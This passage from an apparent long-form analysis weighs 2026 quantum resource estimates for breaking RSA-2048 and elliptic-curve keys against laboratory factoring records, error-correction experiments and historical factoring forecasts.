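| Cain and colleagues, smallest | March 2026 | 11,033 | 120 years | 1 millisecond | 480 | Dense codes on movable atoms |
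| Cain and colleagues, fastest | March 2026 | 102,000 | 97 days | 1 millisecond | 9.9 | Many logical operations at once |
| Xue and Covey, all runs on one machine | May 2026 | 477,500 | 5.2 years | 1 millisecond | 905 | Fast links between modules |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 1 microsecond | 0.07 | A century between bit flips |
| The same, assumption relaxed | October 2026 | 45,000 | at least 3.14 days | 1 microsecond | 0.14 | An hour between bit flips |

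The 2026 estimates differ by a factor of more than 12,000 in qubit-days, though the papers appeared within nine months of one another and all start from arithmetic that Gidney had published. The machine with the fewest qubits needs about a hundred times as many qubit-days as Gidney's. Most headlines ranked the designs by qubit count, which is a poor guide to which would threaten a key first.

### Where the difficulty went

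A common criticism of the new estimates is that they reduce the number of qubits by making other parts of the machine harder to build. Google researchers including Babbush, Zalcman and Gidney made this criticism of the Pinnacle design in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026). A surface-code chip connects each qubit to four others in a flat layout. They read the Pinnacle design as needing ten connections per qubit, with wires that cross. Each extra connection is another part that can have a manufacturing defect, so a small chip of this kind may be harder to make with low error rates than a larger, simpler one.

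Babbush and colleagues also complained that the Pinnacle codes lack extensive simulations and efficient decoders. A decoder is a program on an ordinary computer that uses the results of the error checks to work out which errors occurred. If it is too slow, the quantum computer has to wait. Xue and Covey put decoding at 30 to 100 milliseconds for LDPC codes, compared with about one millisecond for the surface code. They added that nobody had yet demonstrated even the most basic operations on data in LDPC codes. Cain and colleagues' running times count only the rounds of error checking, at one millisecond each. If the machine had to wait 30 milliseconds for its decoder every round, their 97 days would become about eight years.

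The one-millisecond round is itself a target, since a round took several milliseconds on a smaller machine in the recent atom experiment that Cain and colleagues cite. Andersen and Greplova, who work on chip-based qubits in Delft, expect the main difficulty with atoms to be speed, stability and control (*What do new quantum resource estimates mean for encryption?*, 2026). Experimenters have already trapped 6,100 atoms in one array, but not computed on them, and have run error-corrected operations on up to about 500.

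The designers can reasonably reply that the connections in *The Pinnacle Architecture* have to span only one block, and blocks stay the same size as the machine grows, so the wiring does not get harder with scale. Atoms need no wiring. Harry Zhou, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Physics World that even superconducting chips might acquire the necessary connections on a timescale of more than ten years. Cain and colleagues also list several ways to speed up atom-based machines, including faster readout. Almost all of the disadvantage of their 102,000-atom machine comes from slow hardware. If it could somehow run at a microsecond per round, it would need about 10,000 qubit-days, fewer than the cat-qubit machine needs.

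All these researchers have a stake in their estimates. Google builds surface-code chips, everyone who wrote the atom estimate owns shares in Oratomic, and Alice & Bob sells cat qubits. I do not expect any of them to choose the assumptions least favourable to their own machine.

The criticism seems strongest against the Pinnacle design on superconducting chips, and weaker against atoms, where long connections are easy to make and the problem is speed. It also doesn't change the most important effect on a forecast. Every additional plausible design brings forward the expected date of breaking RSA-2048, even if each one will probably fail, because only one has to work. Someone who follows only the surface code will tend to predict too late a date.

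### An elliptic-curve estimate with the circuit withheld

Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other widely used public-key system, protects web connections and nearly all cryptocurrencies. To break it, an attacker has to find a secret number that links two points on a curve. This is so hard for ordinary computers that 256-bit keys are considered at least as safe as RSA's 2,048-bit keys. Shor's algorithm works on both systems and is easier to run against shorter keys.

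On 31 March 2026, Babbush and colleagues announced two designs for breaking a 256-bit key. One uses 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffolis, the other 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million. Both need about as many logical qubits as Gidney's design for RSA-2048, but seventy to ninety times fewer Toffolis. At 15 microseconds per Toffoli, the computation takes 18 to 23 minutes. They estimate that it needs fewer than half a million physical qubits on the same kind of grid that Gidney assumed. The previous best estimate was about nine million, for a different type of machine. An attacker can do half the work before knowing which key to break, which leaves about nine minutes, slightly less than the average time Bitcoin takes to record a payment.

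The team had published its RSA work in full in 2019 and 2025, but it withheld these designs because it thought detailed instructions had become too useful to attackers. It still wanted to publish the numbers, because people who overestimate the resources an attack needs may put off replacing their systems. Publishing them without evidence would have caused trouble too. A cryptocurrency's value depends on confidence in it, so even a false announcement that its signatures are weak could do damage.

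They used a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. They first published a digital fingerprint of each secret circuit, which commits them to that circuit. A public program then tests the circuit on about 9,000 random inputs, checks the answers and counts the qubits and Toffolis. The program derives the inputs from the circuit itself, so nobody can pick easy ones. Finally, a cryptographic tool produces a short certificate that the program ran on the circuit with that fingerprint and that the circuit passed. Anyone can check the certificate without seeing the circuit.

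A circuit that gave a wrong answer for one input in a hundred would have about a 1 in 10³⁹ chance of passing all 9,000 random tests, so luck is not a serious worry. However, the proof relies on idealised assumptions about the fingerprinting function. One reader of Aaronson's blog objected that a fingerprint of an unknown object proves nothing. Gidney replied that the certificate shows the fingerprint belongs to a circuit that passed the tests, and the reader withdrew the objection.

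The certificate covers only part of the headline estimate, however. It shows that a circuit of a stated size exists for adding two points on the curve, the step that takes up most of the algorithm. A standard argument, which other specialists can check, extends this result to the whole computation. The figure of half a million physical qubits also depends on the usual assumptions about error rates and speed, which no proof of this kind can certify. Like the computer-checked theorem about the 2019 RSA design, the certificate verifies part of the logical estimate but not the hardware assumptions.

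Cain and colleagues were able to use the published counts in a paper released the same day, taking the mix of operations from older published designs. They estimate that about 26,000 atoms could break a 256-bit key in ten days.

### The argument over publishing

In February, Aaronson had already suggested that quantum researchers might need to discuss whether to keep publishing work like the Pinnacle estimate. The cryptographer Nadia Heninger told him that her field had debated this for decades and firmly favoured publishing, after a waiting period that is often 90 days. He found this persuasive. In his post on the Pinnacle estimate, he wrote that any help a paper gives hackers has to be weighed against the clear public warning it gives everyone else.

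Google's result made him waver. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* (2026), he compared it to Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls's 1940 calculation of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. They kept the answer secret, though physicists had published their results on fission only a year earlier. He asked whether quantum computing researchers were about to make the same move to secrecy. The security experts he most respected again told him to publish, and said that if publishing frightened people who still used vulnerable systems, perhaps they needed to be frightened.

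The comparison with uranium is weak in one respect, because anyone who reads that elliptic-curve keys are weakening can start moving to post-quantum cryptography, while cities could not protect themselves from a bomb by reading a paper about it. Heninger's precedent doesn't fit perfectly either. A waiting period makes sense when the software company can repair the flaw before the period ends, but replacing public-key cryptography takes years. Babbush and colleagues point out that researchers already hold back details for longer when a flaw is in hardware or in a technical standard. Ninety days would change almost nothing here, so the practical choice is between publishing now and withholding for years.

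Withholding the method for years may not work. Aaronson expected that other groups might soon find the smaller circuit once they knew it existed, and Zhou said much the same to Physics World. Another reader of Aaronson's blog recalled that in 2017 researchers had announced an attack on an ordinary cryptographic system without giving the details, and that somebody had reconstructed it within a week. This kind of secrecy delays others, but the benefit of the delay is hard to judge because no existing machine could run the circuit.

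### How near the floor may be

Estimates can't fall forever. The lowest practical estimate fell from 20 million qubits in 2019 to 22,593 in 2026, a factor of about 885. Another fall by that factor would bring it to about 26 qubits, too few to factor a 617-digit number.

When a reader asked Aaronson how much further the estimates could fall after Google's result, he answered in the comments on his April post that returns must diminish at some point. He thought a machine could hardly use fewer qubits than the key has bits, which would put the estimates at no more than about a hundred times the minimum. That is correct for the atom machine, whose 26,000 qubits are about a hundred times the key's 256 bits, but Google's estimate of half a million qubits is almost two thousand times that number.

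For RSA, though, Gidney's 2025 design already goes below this floor, since it needs only 1,409 logical qubits to break a 2,048-bit key. Aaronson was answering a blog comment about elliptic curves, where no published design comes close to 256 logical qubits. Still, specialists held the same kind of intuition about RSA until 2024.

Error correction gives a safer lower bound. Every logical qubit needs at least one physical qubit, so a machine that uses 1,409 logical qubits needs at least 1,409 physical ones. The cat-qubit design uses about 16 times that minimum, and the smallest atom design about eight times. Cain and colleagues think their qubit counts are nearly optimal, with perhaps another factor of two to gain from denser codes. They expect larger savings only from algorithms that use fewer logical qubits or from better hardware, though running times could still fall much further.

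This floor holds only for a given algorithm, and nobody has proved that no better algorithm exists. It is still useful to a forecaster for the most ambitious machines, where better error correction alone can lower the count by about another factor of ten, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether engineers can build them. For the plain grid, which needs more than 600 physical qubits per logical one, the floor is too far below the estimate to help.

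### When the public record may be out of date

In December 2026, AI companies became part of the same debate. On December 3, the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research, and to confine any later work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The Financial Times reported that unpublished findings had concerned the agency. Anthropic had published other results in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and another on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use.

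In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had told the government about weaknesses their work had uncovered, and said that the public faced no immediate threat. They had limited access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likened the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA then disputed the reports, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. Whether anyone asked for a pause remains contested, but the companies say they have findings they are not publishing.

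A published estimate still means the same thing to a forecaster, but the lack of a better one is now weaker evidence. Between 2019 and 2025, the leading groups published in full, so a year without a better estimate was fair evidence that nobody had made much progress. Since March 2026, it could also mean that somebody has made progress and kept it private.

Google withheld the method behind its elliptic-curve result, but this does forecasters fairly little harm because the numbers are public and checkable. However, outsiders can't work out how much of the fall in the estimate came from the algorithm and how much from error correction, as they could with Gidney's 2025 paper, so they can't use that breakdown to judge where the next saving might come from.

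The December reports are much harder to use. They contain no estimate, and an agency might ask for a pause out of caution as easily as out of alarm. They also show that secrecy can push outsiders' beliefs too far in the other direction. Faisal describes nervous cryptocurrency markets and online rumours that Anthropic had broken a major cipher such as RSA, but reports that RSA-2048 was not broken.

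The public record gives only a rough idea of how large a private lead could be. At the pace of 2012 to 2025, when estimates halved every 1.2 to 1.4 years, a group one year ahead of the literature would need a little over half as many qubits as the best published design. Some of that progress came in large jumps, however, and a group that had privately made the 2025 improvement would have been ahead by a factor of twenty. Several companies and universities are competing on this problem and most still publish, which makes a long private lead less likely. The cat-qubit paper and Sharma and Lau's design, for example, both appeared in full after Google had stopped releasing its circuits.

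In the comments on his April post, Aaronson argued that, given this kind of uncertainty, someone forecasting useful applications of quantum computers should lean towards later dates, while someone forecasting codebreaking should lean towards earlier ones. The possibility of unpublished progress strengthens his argument about codebreaking, since a private result can only lower the number of qubits known to be enough.

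## Laboratory experiments and the demand to see a number factored

Nobody has built any of the machines described in the estimates for RSA-2048. Factoring on existing quantum computers has barely advanced in 25 years, and many people take this as a reason to ignore the estimates.

### The sceptic's case

A group at IBM factored 15 on a quantum computer in 2001, and another group reported factoring 21 in 2012. A third tried to factor 35 in 2019 and failed. Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025), in *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer*, matched these results with a VIC-20 home computer from 1981, an abacus and a dog named Scribble. Scribble's three barks gave a factor of both 15 and 21, and five barks gave a factor of 35, a larger number than the quantum experiments had factored.

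As far as Gutmann and Neuhaus could find, everyone who has factored a number on a quantum computer has either chosen an unusually easy number or done most of the work beforehand on an ordinary computer.

The 2012 experiment on 21 used a "compiled" version of Shor's algorithm. Its designers left out parts of the circuit that they could tell were unnecessary only because they already knew the factors. In 2013, John Smolin, Graeme Smith and Alexander Vargo showed that someone who knows the factors can design a circuit that "factors" any product of two different odd primes with two qubits, and their examples included a number with 20,000 digits. Gutmann and Neuhaus think the 2001 factoring of 15 has the same flaw. Gidney judges it less harshly because its circuit did carry out the multiplications, though he notes a debate about whether that type of machine was properly quantum.

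Other records depend on choosing numbers that are easy to factor. In 2024 researchers announced that they had factored 2,048-bit numbers on a D-Wave machine, and at least one article reported that they had broken RSA. But the two factors of each number differed by only 2 or 6, so both were very close to its square root. RSA software would not normally accept primes this close together. Gutmann and Neuhaus wrote a square-root program for the VIC-20 home computer. Running on an emulator, it factored all ten of the published numbers, and the real machine would need about 16.5 seconds for each.

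In 2019 the start-up Zapata Computing factored 1,099,551,473,989 by converting the problem into a general optimisation problem, which needed only three qubits. In *Quantum computing motte-and-baileys*, Aaronson found nothing false in the company's paper but objected that the conversion throws away the mathematical structure that makes Shor's algorithm fast, so there is no reason to expect the method to beat trying divisors one by one. Jonathan Olson of Zapata replied that the paper had said it "remains to be seen" whether the method would scale. Aaronson answered that this phrase misled readers by omission.

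Gutmann and Neuhaus propose a fairer test. A third party would multiply two random primes of 64 or 128 bits and discard the primes. The experimenters would have to recover the primes for ten such products, without first using an ordinary computer to convert the problem into a different one. The test is modest, since a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, can factor numbers of that size.

In *Extrapolating quantum factoring*, Cook extrapolates from the largest numbers quantum computers have factored, while admitting that two data points are a ridiculous basis. The record went from 15 to 21 in about a decade, a gain of half a bit. At that pace, a 1,024-bit key would last another 20,000 years. If the number of bits doubled every decade, the key would last about a century. Cook also fitted a steeper curve that reaches 1,024 bits in 2035, but on that curve quantum computers should have been factoring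 40-bit numbers by 2025. Anyone who expects RSA to fall by 2035 therefore has to explain why progress would be so slow at first and so fast later.

### Doubts about large machines in principle

Some sceptics have reasons that do not depend on the factoring record. The mathematician Gil Kalai accepts quantum mechanics but suspects that noise will always prevent fault tolerance. He thinks the theory of fault tolerance makes unjustified assumptions about errors, especially the assumption that errors in different places are mostly independent. An error-correcting code gives little protection if many qubits fail together.

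In *Quantum Computing*, a talk to national security officials, Aaronson (2024) replied with evidence from experiments that ran random circuits on up-to-date chips. The reliability of the output fell exponentially as the number of qubits grew, as it would if errors were independent. Correlated errors should have made it fall faster. He also challenged Kalai's side to describe a kind of noise that would prevent quantum computers from working but not ordinary ones. The experiments are good evidence about today's chips, but they did not use error correction, so they could not reveal a problem that appears only in large error-corrected machines.

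The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov has objected that describing the state of a thousand-qubit machine takes about 10³⁰⁰ continuously varying numbers, and that nobody could ever control so many. The usual answer is that nobody has to, because checking for errors turns a small drift in a qubit into either no error or a complete flip. The machine then only needs to find and undo the flips.

Tim Palmer, a physicist at Oxford, doubts quantum mechanics itself. In *Rational Quantum Mechanics* (2025), he proposes a change to its mathematics and predicts that no quantum computer will ever factor an RSA-2048 number. He thinks experiments could test the theory in less than five years. According to *The 1,000-Qubit Ceiling That Probably Isn't* (2026), the theory would limit machines to roughly 1,000 useful qubits, and some security staff who had been putting off post-quantum cryptography took this as a reason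 to wait longer. Aaronson credits Palmer with risking a concrete prediction and expects experiments to refute it before long.

Factoring 21 needs far fewer qubits than Palmer's ceiling of 1,000, so the small factorings that people ask for would not settle the question even for a sceptic like him.

### Why 21 is so much harder than 15

Gidney begins his reply to the factoring record by counting entangling gates, which link two qubits. By his count, the circuit that factored 15 has 21 of these gates, while his own circuit for factoring 21 has 2,405, or 115 times as many. (His breakdown of the smaller circuit, six two-qubit gates plus two Toffolis worth six each, adds up to 18, not 21, which would make the ratio 134.) When he asks people to guess, they tend to say that factoring 21 takes 25% more gates than factoring 15, or perhaps twice as many.

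Nearly all the work in Shor's algorithm is multiplication. Factoring an n-bit number takes 2n multiplications, each by a constant found by squaring the previous one and taking the remainder after dividing by the number being factored. For 15, starting from 2, the eight constants are 2, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so six of the eight steps can be skipped. The first multiplication always takes almost no work, because the machine starts from a known value. That leaves the multiplication by 4, which the machine can do by rearranging bits because 15 is one less than a power of two. These shortcuts are available for 15 whichever starting constant the experimenter picks.

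For 21, the ten constants are 2, 4, 16, 4, 16 and so on, and none is 1. The first multiplication still takes few gates, but each of the other nine takes 41 Toffolis, even after colleagues ran compute-intensive searches for a better circuit. Gidney thinks that with a normal amount of optimisation, the circuit would be 500 times as large as the one for 15.

The factoring record therefore starts with an unusually easy number, 15, which makes later progress look slower than it was. Judged by gate count alone, though, 21 is not far out of reach today. If each entangling gate fails one time in a thousand and nothing else goes wrong, the circuit for 15 runs without a fault 98% of the time and the circuit for 21 about 9% of the time. In the late 1990s, by Aaronson's account, a gate that worked half the time could earn a paper in *Science* or *Nature*. With gates like that, the 2,405 needed for 21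 would have had no realistic chance of all working.

Gidney expects that a proper factoring of 21 will need error correction, which could require a hundred times as many qubits on top of the hundredfold increase in gates. An experimenter might get the right answer sooner by running a machine without error correction many times, but it would be hard to tell whether the machine had done the factoring.

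### A prize for breaking small keys

The QDay Prize ran into this difficulty. Its organiser, Project11, offered one bitcoin, worth about $77,000 in April 2026, to whoever solved the largest problem with Shor's algorithm on an existing quantum computer. That month it announced that the winner had broken a 15-bit elliptic-curve key, "a 512x jump" from the previous public demonstration. A programmer named Yuval Adam then replaced the quantum computer in the winning code with random numbers and got indistinguishable results.

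In *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize*, Gidney (2026) recalls warning the organisers of this a year earlier, when he declined to enter. A 15-bit key has only about 33,000 possible values, and an ordinary computer can check each candidate the quantum computer produces, so enough random candidates will include the right one. Shor's algorithm therefore succeeds on small problems no matter how badly the quantum computer works. Gidney had already made this point in a 2025 joke paper, which "factored" every number up to 255 and did so just as quickly when a random number generator replaced the quantum computer.

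The winner's circuit looked correct to Gidney, so the entrant may well have believed in the result. The organisers first replied that three independent physicists had judged the entry against the rules. Gidney answered that the rules were wrong, since the same entry would have succeeded in 1996, when quantum computers barely existed. The organisers accepted his criticism within a day of its publication.

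Another claim had circulated in March, for a new quantum factoring algorithm. According to a commenter on a post by Schneier (2026), Aaronson concluded that the method relies on an ordinary computer for a step that takes exponentially longer as numbers grow. The largest number in the paper's tests was 1363.

Asking a machine to factor a small number can therefore mislead, because a good machine may be unable to factor 21 properly, while a useless one can break a 15-bit key. Gutmann and Neuhaus's proposed test would rule out the useless machine, because nobody finds a random 64-bit prime by luck. But every machine would fail it until error correction works on a fairly large scale, so the test could not distinguish steady progress from none.

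### Protected bits, 2014 to 2024

Gidney suggests watching whether error-correcting codes get more reliable as they grow, and whether engineers solve basic problems of scale, such as replacing atoms that escape during a calculation. *Quantum Error Correction goes FOOM* (Gidney, 2025) gives a record of error correction by a group that began at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and later moved to Google. The group stored an ordinary bit in a row of qubits and repeatedly compared neighbours to find flips.

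| Year | Physical qubits | Half-life of the protected bit |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 9 | 100 microseconds |
| 2021 | 21 | 3 milliseconds |
| 2023 | 51 | 300 milliseconds |
| 2024 | 59 | 2 hours |

The 2014 result was useless as storage, but nine qubits kept the bit longer than five did, and longer than any single qubit. Gidney explains the later jump with a simple model. The lifetime L of the bit is

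L = C × λ^q,

where q is the number of qubits, λ measures their quality and C is a starting constant. Every extra qubit multiplies the lifetime by λ. Suppose that λ stays at 2 and engineers double the number of qubits every year, so that q = 2^t after t years. Then

L = C × 2^(2^t).

The bit's lifetime grows doubly exponentially with time, because the number of qubits grows exponentially with time and the lifetime grows exponentially with the number of qubits. If C is one microsecond, the bit lasts 256 microseconds after three years, 66 milliseconds after four, 72 minutes after five, and more than half a million years after six. Anyone who waited for a bit to survive one second before taking the work seriously would still be waiting after four years, and the problem would be solved a year later.

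The real record only loosely follows this formula. The number of qubits rose from 9 to 59 in ten years, doubling every 3.7 years, and the biggest jump in lifetime came with just eight extra qubits. Cosmic rays and other high-energy particles had occasionally disabled the whole chip, and Gidney attributes the jump to a 2024 design change that reduced the damage. Without such obstacles, he writes, the bit would already have lasted too long to measure in 2023.

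He calls these obstacles hurdles, and each one limits the lifetime in a way that adding qubits cannot fix. Another hurdle is leakage, in which a qubit sometimes jumps into a state that is neither 0 nor 1. Leaked qubits build up and ruin the calculation unless the machine keeps resetting them. Researchers have overcome one hurdle after another, but the model doesn't guarantee that they will overcome the next. The correlated noise that Kalai suspects would be a hurdle that nobody can overcome.

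A bit is also easier to protect than a qubit, because a qubit suffers phase flips as well as bit flips, and the simple row of copies makes phase flips worse. The surface code protects against both. The best surface code experiment in 2024 had an error rate of 0.1% per round of checks. Quadrupling the number of physical qubits squares the error rate, so if the quality of the qubits stayed the same, one quadrupling would reduce the rate to one error in a million rounds and a second to one in a trillion, which is about the rate needed to break RSA-2048.

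On this basis Gidney expects quality to stop being a barrier within five years. He makes no such forecast for quantity and speed, which he lists as separate barriers. When a reader asked about the model, Aaronson agreed that progress would probably look like a sudden jump from outside, though continuous from close up, and said he did not know how long it would take.

### Logical qubits in 2026

Larger codes are more reliable only when the physical error rate is below a threshold. Quanta Magazine reported in December 2024 that Google's researchers had got below the threshold with the surface code. Their largest logical qubit, made of about 100 physical ones, lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. According to *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026), the researchers worked out the errors after the run instead of during it, and performed no operations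 on the logical qubit.

A year later a team at the University of Science and Technology of China also got below the threshold. Quantum Computing Report gives their suppression factor as 1.40, meaning each step up in code size divided the error rate by 1.40.

The best result of 2026 is far ahead of this. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, used Helios, a Quantinuum machine with 98 ions (charged atoms) as its qubits. With codes of 13, 37 and 73 ions, the error rate per round fell from 550 in a million to 38 and then to 5, a suppression factor of about 12 per step. If that factor held, six more steps would bring the rate to about two in a trillion. At a factor of 1.40, the same improvement would take 44 steps.

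They also made progress on leakage, one of Gidney's hurdles, which affects ions too. A new way of using lasers to return leaked ions to use cut the logical error rate fourfold in the smallest code and eightfold in the next smallest.

The rate of five in a million comes from only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 rounds each, so the true rate could easily be half or nearly double that. Lavasani and colleagues decoded the errors after the experiment, though some of their decoders looked fast enough to keep up with the machine. They tested logical gates only on the two smaller codes, because two copies of the largest code would not fit on Helios. Robin Blume-Kohout, a physicist at Sandia National Laboratories, called the result "a significant milestone" and thought a scaled-up version could do useful work with "less than a million physical qubits".

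Ivezic (2026) argues in *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios* that speed is now the constraint. Each round of checks on the ions takes milliseconds, and even at one millisecond per round, Gidney's five-day calculation for RSA-2048 would take more than 13 years.

Other groups and other Quantinuum teams have moved from storing logical qubits to computing with them. Berthusen, Lavasani and Benhemou (2026), in *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, encoded two logical qubits in a block of 20 ions and corrected errors while running gates on them. The gates failed about three times in 10,000. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) reports moving logical qubits around on a 107-qubit superconducting chip and running gates on them, which the surface-code estimates assume can be done. According to Quantum.world's *The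 Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026), Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase ran complete algorithms on up to 12 error-corrected logical qubits but said they had not established fault tolerance for the whole computation.

The lowest paper estimates depend on LDPC codes, which are further behind. An early test on a superconducting chip had an error rate of about 9% per logical qubit per round. *Breakeven demonstration of quantum low-density parity-check codes* (2026) improved on that by a factor of four for phase flips and nine for bit flips. This is quick progress, but the error rate is probably still above 1%, thousands of times higher than in the best Helios code.

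### Logical-qubit counts can flatter too

Now that factoring records impress fewer people, companies advertise their number of logical qubits, which should be treated with the same suspicion. In September 2026 Infleqtion reported 30 logical qubits made from 80 atoms. Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, points out that Infleqtion's code can detect an error but not correct it. When it detects one, the experimenters can only discard the run. The share of runs that survive shrinks exponentially as calculations get longer, so discarding runs cannot work for the billions of steps needed to break RSA-2048.

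The same confusion surrounded a calculation on 70 logical qubits by IBM and the University of Chicago. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, credited error correction with making the result trustworthy. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), the researchers' own paper, instead describes detecting errors and keeping only the runs that pass. The researchers could guarantee a fidelity of 0.349 for those runs, where 1 would be a perfect match with the intended state.

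The experiment is still impressive. It used 2,415 two-qubit operations, almost exactly as many as Gidney's circuit for factoring 21. But it included only 468 T gates, each of which uses up one magic state, while factoring 21 would take 2,583 T gates at the textbook rate of seven per Toffoli.

### Asking for a small nuclear explosion

In April 2026 a reader of Aaronson's blog offered to bet $10 that no quantum computer would factor 100 before 2426, assuming that each successive composite number would take five years of worldwide effort. Aaronson answered that, to someone who understands fault tolerance, asking when a quantum computer will factor 35 is like asking the Manhattan Project physicists in 1943 when they would produce "at least a small nuclear explosion".

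A chain reaction dies out in a piece of uranium below the critical mass, so a project with nearly enough uranium still can't produce even a small explosion. Aaronson suggested that a better-informed visitor in 1943 would have asked how much uranium-235 and plutonium the project had made, what the estimated critical mass was and how much the factories would produce each month. The corresponding questions today are how reliable two-qubit gates are, what threshold they have to beat and how much overhead error correction adds. He wrote that no number a quantum computer factors will be impressive until error correction works, and that the numbers will then grow astonishingly fast.

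The comparison assumes that the theory is right, which Kalai and Palmer dispute. It also gains credibility from a project that succeeded, but promoters of a technology that will never work could use it to excuse their lack of results. Another reader of the blog compared quantum researchers to Wright brothers who, instead of building an aeroplane, wrote papers about how well one would fly if only somebody supplied the engine.

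The physicists of 1943 also had experimental evidence. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had started a self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942, which confirmed the central idea without an explosion. The closest quantum equivalent is a logical qubit that becomes more reliable as its code grows. Google demonstrated one with a surface code in 2024, and the Helios experiment demonstrated a much better one. A sceptic would have had to take far more on trust to accept Aaronson's comparison in 2015 than in 2026.

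Aaronson's questions can also have discouraging answers, so the comparison is not merely an excuse. If the suppression factor dropped as codes grew, or an error rate stopped falling and nobody could find the cause, Kalai's position would gain support long before anyone tried to factor a large number. Aaronson asks sceptics to name the step that will fail between today's machines, with hundreds of qubits and gates that work 99.9% of the time, and full fault tolerance on a few thousand physical qubits. Palmer has come close to naming one, but sceptics who only cite the factoring record have not.

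The reader who made the Wright brothers comparison also asked a better question, about what the smallest meaningful "explosion" would be. Aaronson's answer is factoring 15 again, this time with Shor's algorithm on a fault-tolerant machine. He thinks going from there to RSA-2048 should "merely" be a matter of scaling up.

### How well the demand has worked

People who demanded to see what had really been factored were right about the 2012 result for 21, the Zapata number, the D-Wave numbers and the QDay Prize. Someone who trusted the headlines would have believed that quantum computers broke RSA-2048 in 2024. Much of the debunking came from people who expect quantum computers to work, including Aaronson and Gidney. They usually asked for a control experiment instead of a larger number, checking whether the same result could be obtained without the quantum computer or without knowing the answer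 in advance.

The same demand has worked badly as a measure of progress. The largest number anyone has factored without such help has been 15 since 2001, so by this measure there has been no progress since then. Over the same period, the reliability of two-qubit gates rose to 99.9%, and the lifetime of a protected bit grew by a factor of about 70 million between 2014 and 2024.

A factoring demonstration would also give little warning. In *If quantum computers were such an imminent threat*, Westerbaan extended a chart by Jaques to smaller numbers and concluded that a machine able to factor even a 32-bit number would already be uncomfortably close to breaking RSA-2048. Error correction has a large fixed overhead, and a machine has to handle most of it before it can factor anything of interest.

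None of this proves that a quantum computer large enough to break RSA-2048 will work. Nobody has yet factored even 15 on a fault-tolerant quantum computer, let alone broken RSA-2048. The best logical qubit fails about five times in a million rounds, whereas breaking RSA-2048 would take some 1,400 logical qubits with a failure rate of around one in a trillion. The case that error correction will keep working at that scale still rests on extrapolation, and no experiment has refuted the sceptics who doubt it.

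## Forecasts already tested: factoring on ordinary computers and the critical mass of uranium

Nobody can check the estimates for a quantum attack on RSA-2048 until somebody builds the machine or shows that it can't work, but some older forecasts of the same kind can already be checked. Since 1977 people have estimated how much ordinary computing it takes to factor large numbers, and others have since factored them. In 1940 Frisch and Peierls estimated how much uranium an atomic bomb would need, five years before the first one was built.

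### Forty quadrillion years

In August 1977 Martin Gardner described RSA in his magazine column on mathematical games. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman offered his readers $100 for decoding a message encrypted with a 129-digit public number, now called RSA-129. Gardner reported Rivest's estimate that factoring a number about this size would take 40 quadrillion years on the fastest computers of the day.

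Atkins, Graff and colleagues reported the factors 17 years later, in 1994, in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, a title taken from the decoded message. About 600 volunteers in more than 20 countries had lent 1,600 machines for eight months. The job took roughly 5,000 MIPS-years. A MIPS-year is the work done in a year by a computer that performs a million instructions a second.

The estimate of 40 quadrillion years, often cited as an example of experts being wrong about computing, was far too high even by the standards of 1977. The formula behind Rivest and colleagues' own table of estimates gives about 20,000 years for 129 digits at one operation per microsecond, two trillion times less than Gardner's figure. If each operation counts as one instruction, that is about 20,000 MIPS-years, four times what the volunteers used. The match is partly luck, since an operation on a long number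 takes more than one instruction, but the published count of the work held up well. The mistake was to read "20,000 years" as a waiting time, when a thousand faster machines could share the job.

Atkins and colleagues then made their own forecast. They concluded that 512-bit keys, then in common use, were vulnerable to any organisation willing to spend a few million dollars and wait a few months (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog, *Moore's Law is a Factor in This*, 2009). In 1999 another group factored a 512-bit number, RSA-155, in several months, using about 8,000 MIPS-years of computing.

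### What a new method was worth

RSA-155 has 26 more digits than RSA-129 but took only 1.6 times the work, because the 1999 group used a better method. Both methods look for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the target, the number to be factored. If the target is 1649, 41² leaves 32 and 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product, 6400, is 80². Since 41 × 43 leaves 114, 114² and 80² leave the same remainder. The difference between these two squares is (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194. 34 is a multiple of 17 and 194 is a multiple of 97, and 17 and 97 are the factors of 1649. Shor's algorithm also ends by splitting a difference of two squares.

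Most of the work lies in finding remainders, such as 32 and 200, that break up into small primes. The quadratic sieve, used in 1994, searches through fairly large remainders. The number field sieve, developed around 1990, works with smaller ones, which break up more often. At the textbook growth rate, the quadratic sieve would have needed some 500,000 MIPS-years for RSA-155, about a hundred times as much work as for RSA-129. The number field sieve therefore cut the work by a factor of about sixty at this size, and the reduction is greater for longer numbers.

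Heinrichs and Januszewski report in *cuda-mpqs* that they factored RSA-155 with the older quadratic sieve on 14 July 2026. It is apparently the largest number anyone has factored with that method. Even with graphics processors (GPUs), they did this 27 years after the number field sieve was used to factor the same number on 1999 machines. The true lag is probably shorter, since few people had reason to push the older method.

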